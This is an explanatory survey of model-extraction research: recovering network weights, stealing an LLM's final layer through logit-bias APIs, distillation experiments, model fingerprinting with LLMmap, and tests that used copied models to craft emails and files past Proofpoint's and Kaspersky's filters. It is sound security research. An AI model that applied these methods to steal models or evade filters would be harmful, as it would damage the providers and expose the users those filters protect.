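A kink in a network's output doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. For example, the slopes of 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 1) and 3 · max(0, 1 − 2*x*) both increase by 6 at *x* = 0.5, but the first neuron is active above that point and the second below it. With a single neuron, the flat side of the graph shows where it is inactive. In a large network, the other neurons' contributions hide the flat side. Attackers call this the sign problem, and much of the later research is about solving it.

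Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical attack of this kind in 2019, for networks with a single hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the attack to deeper networks and made it far more precise. The paper treats extraction as code-breaking, with the weights as the secret key and the model's inputs as messages the attacker can choose. Nobody designs neural networks to withstand such attacks, although cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers that do.

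The largest network extracted in the 2020 experiments had 100,480 parameters and recognized handwritten digits. Recovering it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. The 2019 method had used about 1.2 million queries on a network of that size, but its recovered weights were off by as much as 0.3. The deeper networks in the 2020 experiments were much smaller; the largest of them had two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, and took about 370,000 queries.

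The attacker in these experiments knew the network's architecture, could submit any numbers as inputs, and received raw outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Few commercial services offer all of this. Carlini and his co-authors expected later work to relax every assumption except that the network uses ReLU or another piecewise linear activation function.

Later work has relaxed several of these requirements, including the need for scores. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first attack to recover an equivalent ReLU network from labels alone. As in the logistic example, the copy's raw output is correct only up to a constant factor. Other researchers then proposed attacks that run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size and doesn't multiply with every added neuron. Ito,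 Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, challenged that description. The sign problem was still the main obstacle in September 2026, when *Normal Alignment* (2026) reported a way to recover all the signs exactly and in polynomial time, without trying exponentially many combinations. Richer answers still help where they are available. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), for example, exploits outputs that contain several numbers instead of one.

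No extraction method can work efficiently on every network. Jagielski and colleagues proved this by constructing networks that output zero everywhere except in one tiny region. An attacker who hasn't found the region can't know it exists. If each input can take *p* possible values, a network with 3*k* neurons in its hidden layer can require on the order of *p^k* queries. Image pixels usually take 256 values, so 30 neurons could require about 10²⁴ queries. Trained networks rarely behave this way, and practical attacks assume that each neuron switches on or off somewhere the attacker can reach.

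### Why a language model's answers reveal its width

A language model processes a prompt through many layers to produce a list of numbers called the hidden vector, whose length is the model's hidden width. One last layer turns the hidden vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. The last layer is a table of weights *W* with a row for each token and a column for each entry in the hidden vector *h*, and the logits are *Wh*. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the columns of *W*, so the lists have at most as many independent directions as *W* has columns, no matter how many prompts one tries.

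For example, suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens, and its last layer produces the logits *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₁ + *h*₂. Each answer contains three numbers, but the third is always the sum of the first two. Someone who collected a few answers would notice the pattern and conclude that each was computed from only two numbers.

With a real model, the attacker collects complete answers to different prompts and checks whether each new one is a combination of those before it. Once every new answer is such a combination, the number of independent answers equals the model's hidden width. Rounding errors blur this point slightly, but a singular value decomposition of the answers still shows it as a sharp drop in the singular values. The same calculation recovers the last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation. Softmax doesn't prevent this, because log-probabilities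 differ from logits only by an amount that is the same for every token, so the differences between tokens stay the same.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested the method on six open models whose widths were public. For five of the models, the estimate was within 1 of the published width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, and the researchers showed that the model used only 757 of its dimensions.

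### What two teams recovered from OpenAI's models

Commercial services did not return complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. It also let users supply a logit bias, an amount to add to the scores of chosen tokens, which developers use to block or encourage particular words. A user could combine the two features to assemble the whole list by pushing each token in the vocabulary into the top five in turn, reading off its log-probability and subtracting the known bias.

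With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and their colleagues did this to five of its models in early 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

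Despite the low prices, recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries, each only a few tokens long. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, which makes this one of the few extraction results on commercial language models that the owner has checked against the real weights. The researchers deleted the recovered data and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5 models.

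Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and put the cost of their method at under $1,000. The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They suggested a true width of 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only inflate the count. Their guess is reasonable, but the measurement establishes only an upper limit on the width.

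Finlayson and his co-authors then guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width do. This step is weaker, and they acknowledge that the total could be much larger, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

### How providers changed their interfaces

In 2023, OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens in a user's prompt. After Carlini and colleagues later disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The Carlini paper recommends refusing requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, because having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper.

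Restricting log-probabilities alone doesn't keep a model's logits hidden. A user who can set a bias but sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model chooses it instead, and the amount required reveals the difference between the two tokens' logits. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. Finlayson and colleagues believed that OpenAI was relying on the cost of those extra queries for protection. They knew of no way to recover full outputs once a provider removed the logit bias, but developers would then lose a useful control.

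The two teams disagreed about how much providers should worry. Carlini's team saw no immediate practical consequence of someone extracting the last layer, but treated the leak as a flaw to fix before someone extended the attack. Finlayson's team thought that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor build anything better, and preferred to call the leak a feature. The set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature, so customers could use it to detect that a provider had quietly replaced or retrained a model, or was passing off someone else's open model as its own.

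Finlayson and his co-authors are probably right about the width, but their method has another use that gives providers a better reason for caution. Once an attacker has collected enough complete outputs to know a model's signature, each further output takes far fewer queries. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate about 800 instead of 25,000. Complete outputs are excellent material for distillation. The researchers discount this because distillation was already a known threat and their work only made it more efficient, but that efficiency matters a good deal to an attacker with a limited query budget.

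### How far this is from a whole language model

In LLaMA 7B, the last layer has about 131 million parameters, roughly 2% of the model. It also does the least interesting work, since the earlier layers have already processed the prompt. Carlini's team saw no obvious way to extend the method to those layers. The steps before the last layer are not linear, so counting independent directions does not work there.

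The 2024 paper gives five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to commercial language models. These models accept only tokens, so an attacker can't make the tiny input changes needed to measure a slope. Their activation functions are smoother than ReLU. They contain other components, such as attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. Their outputs have limited precision, and they are far larger.

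Researchers have since removed some of these obstacles in the laboratory. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a method for exactly recovering a single attention unit, or head, using a number of queries proportional to the square of the input's dimension. The paper also proves that when several heads are combined, as in real models, different parameters can produce identical behaviour, as they can in ReLU networks.

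In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered an entire transformer block, the repeated unit that forms a language model's layers. The block had eight attention heads, the usual normalization steps and up to 1,049,088 parameters. The attack used between a quarter and half a query per parameter, which was possible because each answer contained 256 numbers. It also worked when the block computed in the low-precision formats that commercial models use. In the coarsest format, the copy's outputs were off by at most 0.8%.

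That deals with the smoother functions, the attention and the limited precision, at least for one block, but the other obstacles remain. Zheng and colleagues used synthetic blocks rather than blocks from a trained language model. They knew each block's architecture, fed it arbitrary numbers in place of tokens, and saw its full output. A user of a commercial service submits words and gets back the result of dozens of blocks in sequence, reduced to text or a handful of log-probabilities. A separate attack from November 2026 handles several layers at once, but it needs the final internal vector for every token and far more precise arithmetic than any provider uses. Its targets were also small synthetic models.

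None of these methods can rebuild a frontier model. The largest block that Zheng and colleagues recovered has about one million parameters, while Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 65B has 65 billion. Someone who wants the abilities of a large commercial model must instead train a copy to imitate its answers, which requires only the plain text of those answers.

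## Laboratory experiments on copying a model's behaviour

An attacker can train a copy by imitation without knowing how the target works inside. If the target's recorded answers cover varied enough inputs, the copy also resembles the target on inputs the attacker never sent. Nobody can calculate in advance how many examples a large network needs for this, so researchers measure it by making copies.

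### Asking, training and choosing the next questions

In the simplest experiments, the attacker collects all the answers and then trains the copy once. Others work in rounds. The attacker sends a first batch of inputs, trains a rough copy on the answers, uses that copy to pick the inputs whose answers would be most informative, and sends those. The attacker repeats this until the query budget runs out.

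The interval-halving search for the point where a label changes shows why this saves queries. If the point lies between 0 and 1, the search locates it to within about a thousandth in ten queries. Random querying takes about 2,000 queries on average to reach the same precision, because nearly all of them fall far from the point and return answers the attacker could have predicted. The savings have been much smaller in real experiments, where inputs such as photographs and sentences vary in thousands of ways at once.

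In active learning, an algorithm selects which inputs a human expert should label. In *ActiveThief*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used the target model instead of the expert. They selected inputs that the copy was least sure about, inputs unlike those already sent, or inputs near the copy's decision boundary. They copied image and text classifiers by querying them with only 10 to 30% of the samples in public datasets.

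### Copying image classifiers with unrelated photographs

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) trained four image classifiers and then copied each one as an outsider would, without using its training photographs, its network design or the meaning of its classes. They sent each classifier 60,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet, a general collection of 1.2 million, and received a confidence score for every class.

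One target identified 200 species of bird, only about 1% of which have a category in ImageNet. The copy still identified 68.0% of the test birds correctly, compared with 76.5% for the target. A likely explanation is that the target scores some species slightly higher than others even for a photograph of a dog, and these differences carry information about the features it uses to tell birds apart. Pictures from another general collection, OpenImages, worked almost as well. The weakest copy, of a model that graded diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, was right on 47.7% of test images, compared with 58.1% for the target.

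Copies kept much of the original model's performance even when the scores were withheld. For the target that sorted pictures into 256 kinds of object, copies trained on the top label alone kept between 76% and 84% of the original performance. They kept 91% with the top two scores, 96% with the top five, and 99% with all the scores rounded to two decimals.

Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing the photographs adaptively. Their program tracked a preference for each category of picture and raised it when pictures in that category drew useful answers. For the bird classifier, 10,000 chosen queries matched 60,000 random ones, but the pool of pictures in that test included the target's own training photographs, which the program could learn to select. When the pool was unrelated to the target, the benefit was mostly marginal. One of the clearer gains was reaching a given accuracy on birds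 1.5 times faster. For the eye-disease model, choosing among ImageNet pictures made the copy worse, at 44.6%. That target gave confident answers to everything, so its scores were little help in choosing the next query.

The best rule for choosing inputs also depended on the pool. Active learning usually favours the inputs with the most uncertain answers, but favouring confident answers worked better here. Choosing by uncertainty worked poorly because a bird classifier's uncertain answers are mostly about pictures that have nothing to do with birds.

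### Inventing the queries

An attacker with no suitable pictures can generate them. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Maini and colleagues (2021) trained a second network, called a generator, alongside the copy. The generator is rewarded for producing images on which the target's and the copy's outputs differ, and the copy is then trained to match the target's outputs on those images. As the copy improves, the generator has to find new images that produce different outputs. *D-ADD* (2025) also describes a variant that looks for images the target classifies with high confidence.

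This takes a great many queries because improving the generator's images requires estimating how the target's scores would change if an image changed slightly. An outsider can do that only by sending slightly altered images and comparing the answers. Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries to copy a classifier of house numbers and 20 million to copy one that recognized ten kinds of object. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also compares the methods, reporting millions of queries for data-free extraction and thousands for Knockoff Nets. Orekondy and colleagues put the going rate for image services in 2019 at one to two dollars per thousand queries. At that rate, 60,000 queries would cost $60 to $120 and 20 million would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Since public photographs are free, few attackers would choose the generator unless the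 target handled images unlike any available.

Nonsense queries can be enough to copy a language model. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) copied services built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and companies adapted to particular tasks. Their queries were random strings of words with a little structure added. For a model that classified whether one sentence followed from another, they changed a few words of the first sentence to make the second. For a model that answered questions about a passage, they wrote a passage of random words and took the question's words from it. The copy of the question-answering model scored 79.1 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct answers, against 90.6 for the target. Using real Wikipedia paragraphs instead of nonsense raised the copy's score to 86.1. The researchers estimated that a successful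 extraction cost a few hundred dollars.

| Experiment | Target | Source of queries | Queries | Copy's accuracy as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orekondy and colleagues | 256 kinds of object | ImageNet photographs | 60,000 | 96% |
| Orekondy and colleagues | 200 bird species | ImageNet photographs | 60,000 | 89% |
| Orekondy and colleagues | 67 kinds of room | ImageNet photographs | 60,000 | 89% |
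| Orekondy and colleagues | Five grades of eye disease | ImageNet photographs | 60,000 | 82% |
| Truong and colleagues | House numbers | Generated images | 2 million | 99% |
| Truong and colleagues | Ten kinds of object | Generated images | 20 million | 92% |
| Krishna and colleagues | Sentiment of film reviews | Random words | 67,000 | 97% |
| Krishna and colleagues | Whether one sentence follows from another | Random words | 393,000 | 89% |

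All the targets in the table returned a score for every class. The shares in the last column overstate how well some copies performed because they include correct answers expected from guessing. With five equally common grades of eye disease, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The target scored 38.1 percentage points above that and the copy 27.7, or about 73% as much. The shares also measure accuracy, not fidelity, which is how often a copy gives the same answer as its target.

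### Copying the abilities of language models

A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, and each token is a small training example. The attacker must choose which of the model's abilities to copy. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, distinguish copying one ability, such as mathematics, from imitating a model's general helpfulness, which typically takes far more data because the prompts must cover many subjects.

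Extra answers bring diminishing returns. A student does somewhat better on the answers it trained on than on new questions, and Diao and colleagues use a standard upper bound on this gap. With *n* independent answers, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Near-duplicates count for less because they aren't independent. The bound doesn't measure how close the student comes to the teacher, which also depends on the student's size and starting abilities and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, on the computing power available for training.

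Two experiments from early 2025 show how few answers from another model can be enough to train a model that is already strong. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues put 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose API returned reasoning traces at the time. They selected 1,000 questions for difficulty, variety and quality, and trained an open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the traces and answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the base version of the same Qwen model on 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. Both teams tested the trained models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American contest for strong secondary-school students, and on MATH-500, a broader and easier set.

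| Examples used in training | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as released) | – | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | Gemini | 36.7% | 90.6% |
| 1,000 chosen for difficulty, variety and quality | Gemini | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| All 59,000 | Gemini | 53.3% | 92.8% |
| 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |

The selected 1,000 examples did nearly as well as the full 59,000, but this doesn't show that an attacker could have managed with 1,000 queries. The researchers collected every answer before choosing, and they favoured questions with long reasoning traces, whose length they could measure only after asking. Their selection therefore reduced training time without reducing the number of queries. On AIME, the selected set's lead over the random one is only four questions out of 30. The last row differs from the others in both teacher and starting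 version, so more data may not account for its whole lead.

DeepSeek's report contains a cleaner comparison. The company also trained the base Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. Without any answers from R1, that model reached only 47.0% on AIME. For a model of that size, training on a stronger model's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. Because DeepSeek owned R1 and did not have to limit its queries, the result shows how useful the answers are but not how hard they are to obtain.

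### Exact reasoning, summaries and further practice

Most large providers now hide the reasoning traces that these experiments relied on, or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, defends this practice partly with the company's own experiment. According to a blogger's summary, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some the exact reasoning traces and others only high-level summaries. After both groups went through a light round of reinforcement learning, the students given exact traces performed better.

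O'Shei does not give the scores, the number of traces or the names of the models. Without the scores, a reader can't judge whether hiding the traces would hinder a copier a lot or only slightly. The level of detail in the summaries also matters, since a detailed enough summary would contain nearly as much information as the trace.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, reached a less reassuring conclusion two months earlier. They trained students on the outputs of closed commercial language models. Some ways of withholding information appeared to work immediately after distillation. But when the researchers trained the students further with reinforcement learning, as a real copier probably would, students trained on approximate traces built from what the APIs readily return improved about as much as those trained on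 full hidden traces.

This is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the student finds, so the student learns nothing from a problem it never solves. A student with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts about 1.6% of the time. If rough traces raise its chance to one in ten, that figure becomes about 81%, and practice can then provide much of the remaining improvement. On this account, the traces only have to help the student solve some problems, and details missing from them matter less as practice continues.

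The two findings don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's student models had only light reinforcement learning, and more of it might have narrowed the gap. The tasks could matter too, since exact traces may help more with long security work, where rewards are rarer, than with short problems that have checkable answers. Javaheri and colleagues' result is the better guide to what a well-funded copier could do, because such a copier can afford the extra training. OpenAI's comparison may be more accurate for a copier with little computing power. OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide its reasoning traces, so its result would be more convincing if outsiders could rerun the comparison.

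### Whether copies gain ability or only style

In 2023 there was good reason to think that imitation was mostly superficial. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But in tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their starting models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not heavily cover. The raters had not noticed that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure without its accuracy.

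The paper concluded that developers would do better to build stronger starting models than to imitate other models. However, when the researchers collected imitation data for a single task, the copies improved substantially on that task. This result could have encouraged someone who wanted to copy only a model's programming ability.

In later work, the kind of answer a model was trained on mattered a great deal. In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on millions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 responses that included step-by-step explanations. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, an earlier imitation model of the same size. The 2025 experiments with reasoning traces went further, and style can't explain their results, because each AIME answer is a whole number from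 0 to 999 and a confident tone doesn't affect the score.

The source of the ability is less clear. A thousand worked solutions are far too few to teach a model mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student model had already learned to reason from its enormous original training data, and that the worked solutions activated this ability. If so, the student learned working habits from Gemini, such as continuing for longer and checking intermediate results, while most of its mathematical ability came from Alibaba's original model. The copier still benefits, but training a weak model on the same solutions would achieve much less.

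The 2023 study found almost no improvement outside the subjects its training data covered, but Anthropic, in its September 2026 threat report, found capability gains in areas that the harvested exchanges barely touched. If Anthropic's finding holds generally, a provider can't judge what a copier has gained from the subjects of its prompts. For example, a campaign aimed at coding might also improve the copy's abilities in biology without using any prompts that would trigger a biology filter.

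General habits of reasoning could produce such a spillover, since planning a solution and checking it are useful in any subject. Extra training on good reasoning text from any source could also produce it. To tell these apart, one would train a second student on the same amount of text from a different teacher and see whether it improved as much. Outsiders can't run that test on Anthropic's data, because the harvested exchanges are private. Until someone repeats the result with public data, it is better treated as a warning to test for spillover than as a measurement of it. The result conflicts with the 2023 study less than it seems to, since copiers in 2026 had much stronger starting models and more informative answers to learn from.

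### How far the results carry over

The experiments on classifiers depended heavily on good starting models. In the Knockoff Nets tests, every target and most copies began as networks that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) confirmed the original results but found that they depended on the models' architectures and on how much detail the API returned. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, reports that the method worked well even across different architectures, provided that both target and copy had started from pretrained networks. This condition is easy to meet, because pretrained image networks are free to download. Copiers of language models can likewise start from very capable open models, and the Chinese developers accused of large copying campaigns also have models of their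 own.

Knowing the target's architecture matters much less for imitation than for recovering exact parameters. Orekondy and colleagues used seven architectures to copy two quite different networks and found that larger copies generally did better, whichever architecture family the target belonged to.

Many experiments give the attacker unusually good data. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) used 60% of each dataset to train the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing, so the attacker's queries came from the same dataset as the target's training data. An outsider copying a hospital's model would not have such a supply of patient records, and the eye-disease results suggest how much that can matter.

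In most of these tests, nobody was monitoring for suspicious queries either. A bird-identification service would have good reason to investigate a customer who sent it 60,000 pictures of furniture, dogs and trucks. Generated images and strings of random words would look even more suspicious. An attacker who had to make the queries look ordinary would have less freedom to choose informative ones, and so would probably need more queries against a monitored service than the published counts suggest.

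In some respects, laboratory experiments understate what a determined copier can do. Academic teams usually work with small student models, one teacher model and modest budgets, whereas a company can combine several teachers and continue training for months. Its results are also harder to interpret because of this. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a researcher's commentary, describes pipelines in which a commercial model writes the first batch of data for a small specialized model, such as one that converts PDF files to text, and the small model then produces much of the training data for a larger one. Researchers in a laboratory can train the same student with and without the target's answers and attribute the difference to copying. Outsiders have no such comparison for a competitor's finished model, so they can't tell from its test scores alone how much of its ability came from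 another company's model.

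## Security researchers' tests of commercial products

The 2016 and 2024 attacks on live APIs used access that the providers offered to developers. Other researchers have tested finished products, some of which exposed more than their owners intended.

### Spam scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint sells email filtering to other companies. In 2019 its filter wrote spam scores into each message's headers, technical information that mail programs usually hide. Two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, noticed that the scores could be used as training data. They presented code called Proof Pudding that year at DerbyCon, a security conference. According to their description, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, the code gathers scored emails and trains a "copy-cat model" on them.

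According to AVID (2023), the AI Vulnerability Database, the filter scored each word in an email on several variables and marked the message as spam if its total was too low. If adding one word moves an email's score from 60 to 64 and both versions reach the inbox, the sender can tell that the word helps only by seeing the scores. Pearce and Landers used their copy to find out what raised scores on the live filter. They then wrote malicious emails that scored well and, by AVID's account, went undetected.

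The flaw was entered as CVE-2019-20634 in CVE, the public list of numbered software vulnerabilities. According to OpenCVE (2020), the entry dates from 30 March 2020 and covers Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. OpenCVE classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Comparison", a class of ordinary programming error that has little to do with leaked scores.

Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, lists a severity of 3.7 out of 10, or "low", under the newer of two scoring systems and 4.3 under the older one. The newer rating is for a difficult attack that leaks a little confidential information and does no other damage to the product. It doesn't account for phishing emails that later get past the filter because the sender studied a copy of it. The rating is therefore a poor guide to what someone could do with the leaked information, though it may be fair for the leak itself.

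Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that the flaw affected every version of the product but disputed how useful the copied model was. It said that Pearce and Landers had modelled an interim score from MLX, a spam-detection engine, and that the product did not use this score directly to block spam. The vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine, the Stateful Composite Scoring Service, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint added that it changed its spam rules every five minutes and that MLX did not detect viruses or malware.

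According to the advisory, a stranger could see the scores if a customer's system accepted a message for a nonexistent address and a later mail server returned it to the sender with the score header attached. Proofpoint recommended checking recipients before delivery to prevent such bounces. Customers could also omit the header without affecting filtering, since they used it mainly to see scores in other systems.

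Proofpoint's argument is reasonable, because a copy of one component is a weaker guide to a system whose other components change by the minute. But the company gave no results from testing crafted emails against the combined system, and any customer who relied on MLX alone had less protection. Proofpoint's own severity calculation marks the flaw as confirmed and the attack code as functional, so the extraction is well established. Neither the CVE record nor the advisory gives the share of crafted emails that reached an inbox.

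MITRE records a test of Kaspersky's antimalware product in which researchers scanned a collection of malicious and clean files and trained a copy of the product's model on the verdicts. The product extracted each file's features on the customer's computer and sent them to the model in the cloud, so the researchers could reverse-engineer the local software to learn which features the model used. They then altered malicious files, keeping the harmful contents, until the copy no longer flagged them. Most of the altered files also got past Kaspersky's model.

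### Copying three translation services

Some products can be copied without a leak of this kind. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied translation services from Google, Bing and Systran using only the text of their translations.

The researchers first tested copying on their own models, measuring quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The target scored 34.6. A copy with the same design, trained on the target's translations of the source sentences it had itself learned from, scored 34.4. A copy with a different design, trained on the target's translations of unrelated text, scored 33.8, though it needed three times as much data. An outsider who didn't know the target's design or training data would therefore lose little translation quality.

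Wallace and his co-authors submitted about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection to the live services and trained copies on the German translations. They tested each copy on news, which resembled the queries, and on TED talks, which did not. They also used BLEU to measure how closely each copy's translations matched the original service's.

| Service | News: original | News: copy | Talks: original | Talks: copy | Agreement on news |
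|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

Agreement in the sixties is higher than it sounds, because a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. In the rehearsal, two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored only 62.1 against each other, while copies scored up to 70.5 against their targets. The copies had learned the targets' particular choices as well as their general competence.

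The commercial advantage was clearest for Nepali, a language with far less translated text to train on. Google scored 22.1 when translating Nepali into English, compared with 15.1 for the best public system. A copy trained on Google's translations of about two million Nepali sentences scored 22.0. Wallace and his co-authors estimated that the data for an English–German copy could cost as little as $10, excluding the computing needed to train it.

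The researchers then used the copies to look for mistakes in the originals. In one test, they made small changes to 200 English sentences so that a chosen German word would come out as its opposite. This worked on the copies for 77% to 87.5% of the sentences, and between 12% and 23% of those successes also worked on the live services. For Google, about 175 sentences worked on the copy, and roughly 38 of those worked on the original. In a second test, they garbled sentences without changing the copy's translation, as someone might do to hide a threat from a filter that checks only the English text. Between 11% and 17.5% of those successes also worked on the live services.

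These rates are high enough to be useful to someone who prepares attacks offline. At Bing's rate of 12% in the first test, an attacker would succeed about once in every eight attempts on the live service. Some errors were much more reliable. For example, a phrase found with a copy of Bing made the real service drop the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 test sentences.

Part of this transfer would have happened without extraction, because translation models tend to share weaknesses. Wallace and his co-authors tested this by preparing the same kind of attack on a model trained on ordinary public translations. These attacks worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks prepared on the copy.

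The team reported its findings to all three companies and deleted its data and models. It also proposed a defence in which a service sometimes returns an alternative translation, chosen to mislead a copy's training. In the rehearsal setting, this lowered the copy's score by 1.8 BLEU points and the service's own score by 0.8.

### Finding out which model a product uses

Many AI products add instructions to the customer's text and pass it to another company's model, often without naming that model. A copier benefits from knowing which model it is, because an open model can be downloaded by anyone, which may leave little to extract, while a commercial one can be reached through its provider. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) point out in *LLMmap* that an attacker who knows the model can do most of the work through the provider's API, away from the application's rate limits and monitoring.

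Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In tests by Pasquini and his co-authors, the open model OpenChat identified itself as ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini as GPT-4. The researchers attribute most such mistakes to training on other models' outputs, usually OpenAI's. Only one of the models they tested gave its exact version. An application can also instruct its model to give a false name.

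LLMmap instead asks a fixed set of eight questions and passes the answers to a small classifier. The researchers chose the questions from about 50 candidates, looking for ones that different models answer differently but that the same model answers in much the same way whatever instructions the application has added. Requests that models refuse meet both criteria well, because each model words refusals in its own way and an application's instructions rarely change that wording.

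The researchers trained the classifier on many applications simulated in-house, which combined different models with 60 sets of instructions and varying amounts of randomness. The classifier then told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. That figure applies when the hidden model is one of the 42. The researchers deliberately did not run the tool on anyone else's product. The model behind a real application might be harder to identify if the application rewrites or filters its answers, and a model released since 2024 would first have to be added to the tool's database.

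An attacker may be able to identify a model without choosing the questions it is asked. *Invisible Traces* (2025) describes a second classifier that identifies a model from its ordinary answers, for cases where direct questioning is not possible, and combines its result with LLMmap's. An application that blocked LLMmap's eight questions could still reveal its model in normal use.

Customers can use the same methods to check what they are buying. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that resell access to language models, reports that testing sites now offer to check whether a service provides the model it advertises. Several resellers have added "model verification passed" badges to their pricing pages.

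### Endpoints that answer strangers

An endpoint is an address where a service accepts requests from other software. Developers sometimes build one for a single partner and fail to check who else is using it. Many developers made this mistake with plugins for OpenAI's plugin store, which opened in 2023. A plugin let ChatGPT send requests to a developer's own server, for instance to look up the weather. Each developer gave OpenAI a manifest, a file listing the server's address and login settings. OpenAI's rules kept this file from users.

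Yan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem*, collected 1,038 plugins and found the manifests of 368 openly available on the web. They then bypassed ChatGPT and sent requests directly to the APIs listed in those manifests. Of the 332 plugins for which they report a result, 173 returned valid information: 141 required no credentials, 24 were supposed to require authentication but responded without it, and eight accepted a token leaked in the manifest. In a thesis, *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system*, co-author Ren (2025) adds that the identifiers in the manifests were long-lived and did not change, so a leaked one would keep working.

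Only 55 of the 159 plugins that returned nothing useful rejected the request for lack of authorization. Another 42 rejected it because the researchers had hit a rate limit, and the rest returned other errors.

OpenAI acknowledged the findings but said that fixing the plugins was outside its scope. The researchers did not contact the developers individually because there were so many. On 9 April 2024, the plugin store's last day, 111 of the 173 plugins still responded to requests from outsiders. Many plugins then continued in its successor, the GPT Store, where 41 still had an API open to anyone.

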